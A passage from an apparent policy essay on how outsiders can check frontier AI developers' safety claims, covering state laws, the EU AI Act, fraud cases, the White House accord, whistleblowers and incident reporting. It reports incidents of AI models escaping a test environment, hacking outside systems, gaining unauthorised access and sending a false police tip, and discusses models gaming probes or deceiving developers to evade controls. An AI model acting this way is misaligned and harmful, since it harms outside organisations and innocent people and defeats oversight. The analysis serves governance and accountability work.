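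Some critics think better behavioural tests would be enough if developers combined them in a structured safety argument, as aircraft makers do. Seth and Sankarapu agree for narrow claims, but say engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how frontier AI might fail. Other critics consider the study of model internals too immature, and some ambitious methods have done worse than simple probes, so Seth and Sankarapu want a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement.

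Two more objections concern priorities. The first is that evaluators mainly need more access. Seth and Sankarapu reply that voluntary access so far has mostly produced more behavioural evidence. The second comes from supporters of AI control, who design safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu see control as complementary, since it limits harm only while the safeguards hold, and legal requirements often concern the model itself.

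The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe may give consistent answers without detecting what matters, and a company could train its model to satisfy the probe. They hope to reduce this risk by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree. As with a second audit, agreement helps only if the methods fail for different reasons.

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot also leaves the original problem largely unsolved. It covers only claims that a verifier can decide using a set of test cases, such as whether a model refuses certain requests, which excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Even a successful pilot would mainly strengthen claims that behavioural tests already support fairly well. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that, if the method fails, governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Lawmakers could do that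 now by asking developers what evidence they have about hidden objectives, instead of asking them to certify that there are none.

### Which governance claims a company can prove

The table sorts typical claims by whether a company could prove them with these methods.

| Claim | Provable? | What the proof needs, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| This policy, model or dataset existed in this form on this date | Now | A published, dated fingerprint |
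| These pass rates follow from the committed applicant records | Now | A proof of simple arithmetic, although the records could be false |
| This score came from this model | Now, for small models | An enclave and a committed test |
| This short reply came from this model | Now, for some large models | About 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time |
| Every reply came from an approved model with its filters on | In principle | Much faster proofs, or GPU enclaves that include the filters |
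| The developer trained the model as it described | In principle | Proofs for far larger models than the ten-million-parameter networks that the Waterloo researchers managed |
| The company runs no other dangerous model | Not this way | Inspectors who can find and account for every chip |
| The test measures the right danger | Not this way | Expert judgement |
| Managers would delay a launch after a bad result | Not this way | A record of what they did in earlier cases |
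| Staff can raise concerns without being punished | Not this way | Evidence from the staff themselves |

Proof is more practical for the retailer than for the frontier developer. Computing pass rates for a few thousand applicants takes far less work than producing one reply from a large language model, so a proof would need little computation. The retailer could show that its posted ratios were correct without releasing anyone's personal data. Applicants could help expose deleted records if each received a receipt and could check that the committed file included their application.

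Cryptography and secure hardware cannot prove claims about judgement, culture or good faith, because no computation can settle what people would do in situations that may not have happened yet. A company can still make bad faith harder to hide. Before a dangerous-capability test, its managers could publish a cryptographic commitment to the score at which they would delay the launch, then reveal that threshold along with the test result. This would prove that they had not moved the threshold after seeing the result, though they might have set it where they expected the model to pass.

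## Penalties, public pledges and insiders who speak out

The law can make it expensive for a company to lie about its managers' good faith, which cryptography cannot prove. A penalty deters a false statement only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the company gains by lying. Legislators set the penalty, but the chance of detection depends on how hard investigators look and whether people inside the company speak out.

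### Turning a published framework into a legal duty

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before the law, a company that broke its own framework mostly risked criticism. The developer still writes the framework itself, though, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If the framework says only that the developer "may consider" a pause, a court would have almost nothing to enforce.

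The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Calling a model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not excuse a late report under SB 53. However, a company could argue that it had released the model mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months.

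SB 53 also forbids a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A literally true but misleading phrase could still break this rule, so Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is not automatically safe. But the state would have to show that the missing detail was important, and the ban does not cover statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

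New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same ban and the same exception. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
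| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |

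### What a $1 million fine deters

A company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so every ten and a half minutes. If the attorney general had a 10% chance of detecting and proving a false statement, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company, and a single large corporate contract can be worth more than that.

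The cap applies to each violation, so if a court treated ten false statements as ten violations, the total could reach $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. That is still only 2% to 5.6% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

California legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At a 5% chance of detection, even a $30 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $1.5 million.

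If the attorney general proved in court that a developer had lied about a safety test, the finding may cost the company more than the fine, because customers could cancel contracts and investors could use the judgment in their own lawsuits. But someone has to bring a case first, and outsiders cannot seek the fines themselves.

A complaint in February 2026 showed how hard it might be to prove a violation of SB 53. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied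 with the law. A court would have to decide what the framework meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had broken it, so a company can benefit under SB 53 from making an unclear promise.

### The Illinois audit

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party every year, starting in January 2028, to audit their compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

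The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles several matters that voluntary reviews leave to negotiation. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take few notes. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, list any material breaches, assess internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

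Under the Illinois act, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as under New York's hiring law and the EU's platform law. The act doesn't require random assignment of auditors, re-checks by a second team or a limit on how often the same firm can return, so an auditor can still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract.

The audit also checks whether a developer follows its framework more than whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily and one with a demanding framework could fail. Readers will need to compare the frameworks before comparing the audit results.

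Redaction could also hinder regulators, because the act requires the developer to send the attorney general only the redacted report, and access on request is also "with redactions". A regulator who suspects that a company has claimed trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding may need another legal power to see the original. The developer must at least describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

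A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so in the first year the fine could be cheaper than a thorough audit. Skipping the audit would look terrible, however, and a second violation could cost $3 million, so a company that cared only about the fine would do better to buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the act.

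### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which most of them have signed, or by other means. The European Commission says its AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during the first year, when it could not yet fine them.

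On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order safeguards and issue fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's cap. With a 5% chance of detection, that fine would deter the company from lying to gain up to $75 million.

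The EU AI Office's power to demand answers may be more useful to outsiders than fines alone. A company can choose which questions to answer in a voluntary report, but it can be fined for giving the Office an incomplete or misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For example, if the Office asks how many incidents there were, the company could be fined for leaving one out.

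The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Later requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, reports that the office had found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission also wanted to know where in the EU the incidents had done harm, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

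These cases may test the limits of the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. If the Act does not cover such escapes, the EU's largest fines would not apply to some of the incidents that most worry the public.

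The Commission treats dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers if that is not enough. This may get information from cooperative companies quickly, but a company that expects several rounds of talks before any fine has less to fear from giving a vague first answer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to test a model, but it needs enough skilled staff to do so before the next model replaces it.

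### Cases over false claims about AI

US regulators have mostly used older laws against false claims about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices statements to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) those to customers. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases over exaggerated claims about using AI, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The table lists these cases and some later ones.

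| Company | Agency and year | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Result when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | It used AI and clients' data to choose investments | It did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
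| Nate | SEC and prosecutors, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 payment |
| IntelliVision | FTC, 2024 | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence | Order to stop, no fine |
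| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | A test found 53% on general text | Order to stop, no fine |

These were all fairly small companies, and none of the cases concerned a frontier developer's safety practices. The agencies picked claims that ordinary evidence could refute. An investigator can count how many drive-through orders a person handled, but can't check a claim like "we develop AI responsibly" that way. The cases therefore discourage precise lies more than vague boasts, as the theory of penalties predicts.

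The amounts are also small. Delphia and Global Predictions together paid $400,000. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of its poor finances, and the threat of a fine does little to deter a company that cannot pay. The charges against Nate's founder, who had raised more than $42 million from investors, are a stronger deterrent because a founder cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

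The FTC expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it, which gives it an advantage that attorneys general may lack under the new state laws. In the IntelliVision case, it did not have to show that the software was biased, only that the company could not support its claim that the software was unbiased. A vendor that has not tested its hiring tool for bias cannot safely advertise it as fair, so the rule removes some of the benefit of never looking, although the vendor can still avoid making any claim about bias.

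The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, which helps explain why several cases ended without a payment. But it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order.

### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic, a frontier developer, became subject to the strictest US rules on corporate statements when it went public in November 2026. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought those shares sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another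 cause.

If investors learned that the offering documents had misdescribed a safeguard, and the shares fell to $73 as a result, the claims could reach $9.8 billion, almost 10,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Buyers have no such claim while the shares trade above $83, so the threat is greatest when the share price is already low.

Statements made after the offering fall under Rule 10b-5, which covers false or misleading statements to investors generally. Investors must prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly and that the statement caused their loss. Senior executives must also personally certify the company's regular financial reports. This gives them a reason to ask their staff for evidence, which is useful to outsiders even if nobody sues.

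Saying nothing remains fairly safe for a company. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that investors cannot sue under this part of the rule over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. A listed developer that says nothing about its filters for biological weapons probably risks less than one that says the filters protect every platform but omits an exception. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over general boasts, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on them. Securities law may therefore push developers towards shorter and vaguer safety reports, unless another law requires the details.

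Risk warnings have the same problem. Anthropic told prospective investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The warning is little evidence of how well Anthropic manages those risks, because both careful and careless developers would include it to help defend against lawsuits. Warnings become more informative once something has gone wrong. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened, so a listed developer that knows of a failure has to be careful about writing that one "could" occur.

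Fraud law also applies to private developers, as the case against Nate's founder shows. But a private developer avoids regular public reports and has far fewer shareholders who might sue. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Those investors can ask for confidential evidence before investing, but the public will not see their questions or the answers.

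Investors also sue over their own losses. If a model harmed thousands of people who owned no shares, securities law would matter only where the company had misled shareholders about the risk and its share price had fallen.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen promises over new duties. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

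- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

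The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

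A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to adopt the standards that the auditor might check. Because the company writes those standards itself, it could choose an auditor first and then set requirements that it already meets. Signing a contract by 31 December will show that a company has an auditor, but outsiders will learn nothing about its controls until the auditor reports, and the announced dates do not require anyone to publish a report.

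Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

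Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring it business and keep out competitors without accreditation. Even so, readers can find the gaps Desai criticises in the accord itself. The case for accreditation needs more caution, because accredited firms already issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that provide little evidence of whether a frontier developer's safeguards work.

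The accord's defenders see its lack of legal force as a strength. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement morally binding. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start". Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, so it tests whether companies will correct themselves without a regulator.

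There is a reasonable argument for starting with promises, since companies can agree on them within weeks and adjust them as auditors learn what works. Voluntary practices can also become law. According to the opening findings of SB 53, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice before California required them, and the accord leaves open the possibility of future laws. But judging by public evidence, companies kept on average only a little over half of their earlier commitments to the White House, and several have weakened promises to pause. The accord sets no penalty for breaking or weakening the new promises.

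A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company describes it falsely. Developers need not sign the accord, but SB 53 forbids them to make misleading public claims that an outside auditor checks their controls for catastrophic risks. The FTC could treat a false claim of this kind as deceiving customers, and misled shareholders could sue. The accord would be much easier to enforce if each company published its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the fee, because investigators could then check specific statements.

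### Employees who know what the records omit

Most evidence about a developer passes through people it employs or pays, and some of them know when a report leaves something out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from doing so.

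A large developer must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking out was a contributing factor in retaliation against them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

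SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from it. Contractors used the platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months, and some of them might have been well placed to notice. Engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety are not covered either, though California's general whistleblower law may help them. SB 53 itself also does not protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

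Illinois has copied most of these rules but not the means of enforcing them. Employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The Illinois act expressly creates no private right to sue, and it does not include retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the AI Office has opened its own channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler.

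Better protection would also make silence more informative. Suppose that 20 employees know about a serious violation, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 64%, and it would rise to 88% if legal protection raised each employee's chance to 10%. Assuming nobody makes a false report, silence would then be about 8.2 times as likely without a violation as with one, up from 2.8 times. If only three people knew, the chance of a report would be just 27% even with the better protection. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a failing that a whole department knows about than a secret among a few executives. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because one dismissal can frighten all 20 people.

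Insiders also have financial reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Even without such terms, employees who still own shares have a reason not to damage the price. The SEC counters this incentive by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million, whereas SB 53 offers no reward.

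### A resignation and a leak at OpenAI

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

Robinson was in an unusually good position to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. Leaving a well-paid job is also costly, so the criticism carries more weight than an anonymous complaint. But people resign for many reasons, and a disappointed employee may describe a disagreement about priorities as a safety failure. "Broken" is also too vague to check, as is OpenAI's answer. OpenAI could support its answer by listing the launches it had delayed, the length of each delay and the test results that caused it. To support the criticism,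 Robinson could identify a report that left out an important finding.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* made a more specific allegation on 29 September, reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A written warning has a date, an author and a recipient, so an auditor could ask for it and check what the recipient did next. The allegation became public only after the hacks. It could still help to assign blame, but a warning to a regulator at the time would have been far more useful because it might have helped to prevent them.

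### Two months to report a false tip

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two months is four times the 15 days allowed by SB 53 and about 20 times the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. Yet Anthropic probably would not have broken any of these deadlines, because the tip does not seem to count as a "critical safety incident". All three states define the term as one of four things:

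- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A false murder tip could send detectives after an innocent person, but one marked as spam meets no part of this definition. Nothing disclosed so far suggests that Claude's four intrusions into outside systems killed or injured anyone, or caused $1 billion of damage, so they may not meet it either. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares regulators many trivial reports, but it also leaves out near misses, which could show,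 before anyone is hurt, that a developer's controls are failing.

For incidents that qualify, California's time limit runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The EU's code of practice also counts from when the developer becomes aware of an incident. A developer that took two months to notice an incident and reported it the next day would comply with all three state laws. A shorter deadline would not make developers notice incidents sooner, and might give a cautious company a reason to search its logs less often.

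Outsiders will see little of what developers report. All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An insurer will not be able to tell from these summaries which developer had the incidents. Victims can sometimes supply what the summaries leave out. The police, for example, had their own copy of the false tip. But victims may not know that an AI model was responsible.

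Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring developers to search their logs at fixed intervals and report near misses in confidence. Each report could include the dates when the event happened, when the company noticed it, and when it told the authorities. A regulator could then compare how long developers take to notice their own failures and publish each developer's average without revealing technical secrets.

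<!-- Note to editor, not for print: the supplied pages held nothing on the SEC and FTC cases, the Midas Project complaint, the Vox report, the securities-law rules (Section 11, Rule 10b-5, Macquarie, SEC awards) or the EU code's 2-to-15-day deadlines. These come from general knowledge and need checking, including for later cases and outcomes. The Robinson, Philadelphia and Anthropic flotation facts come from the background digest. -->
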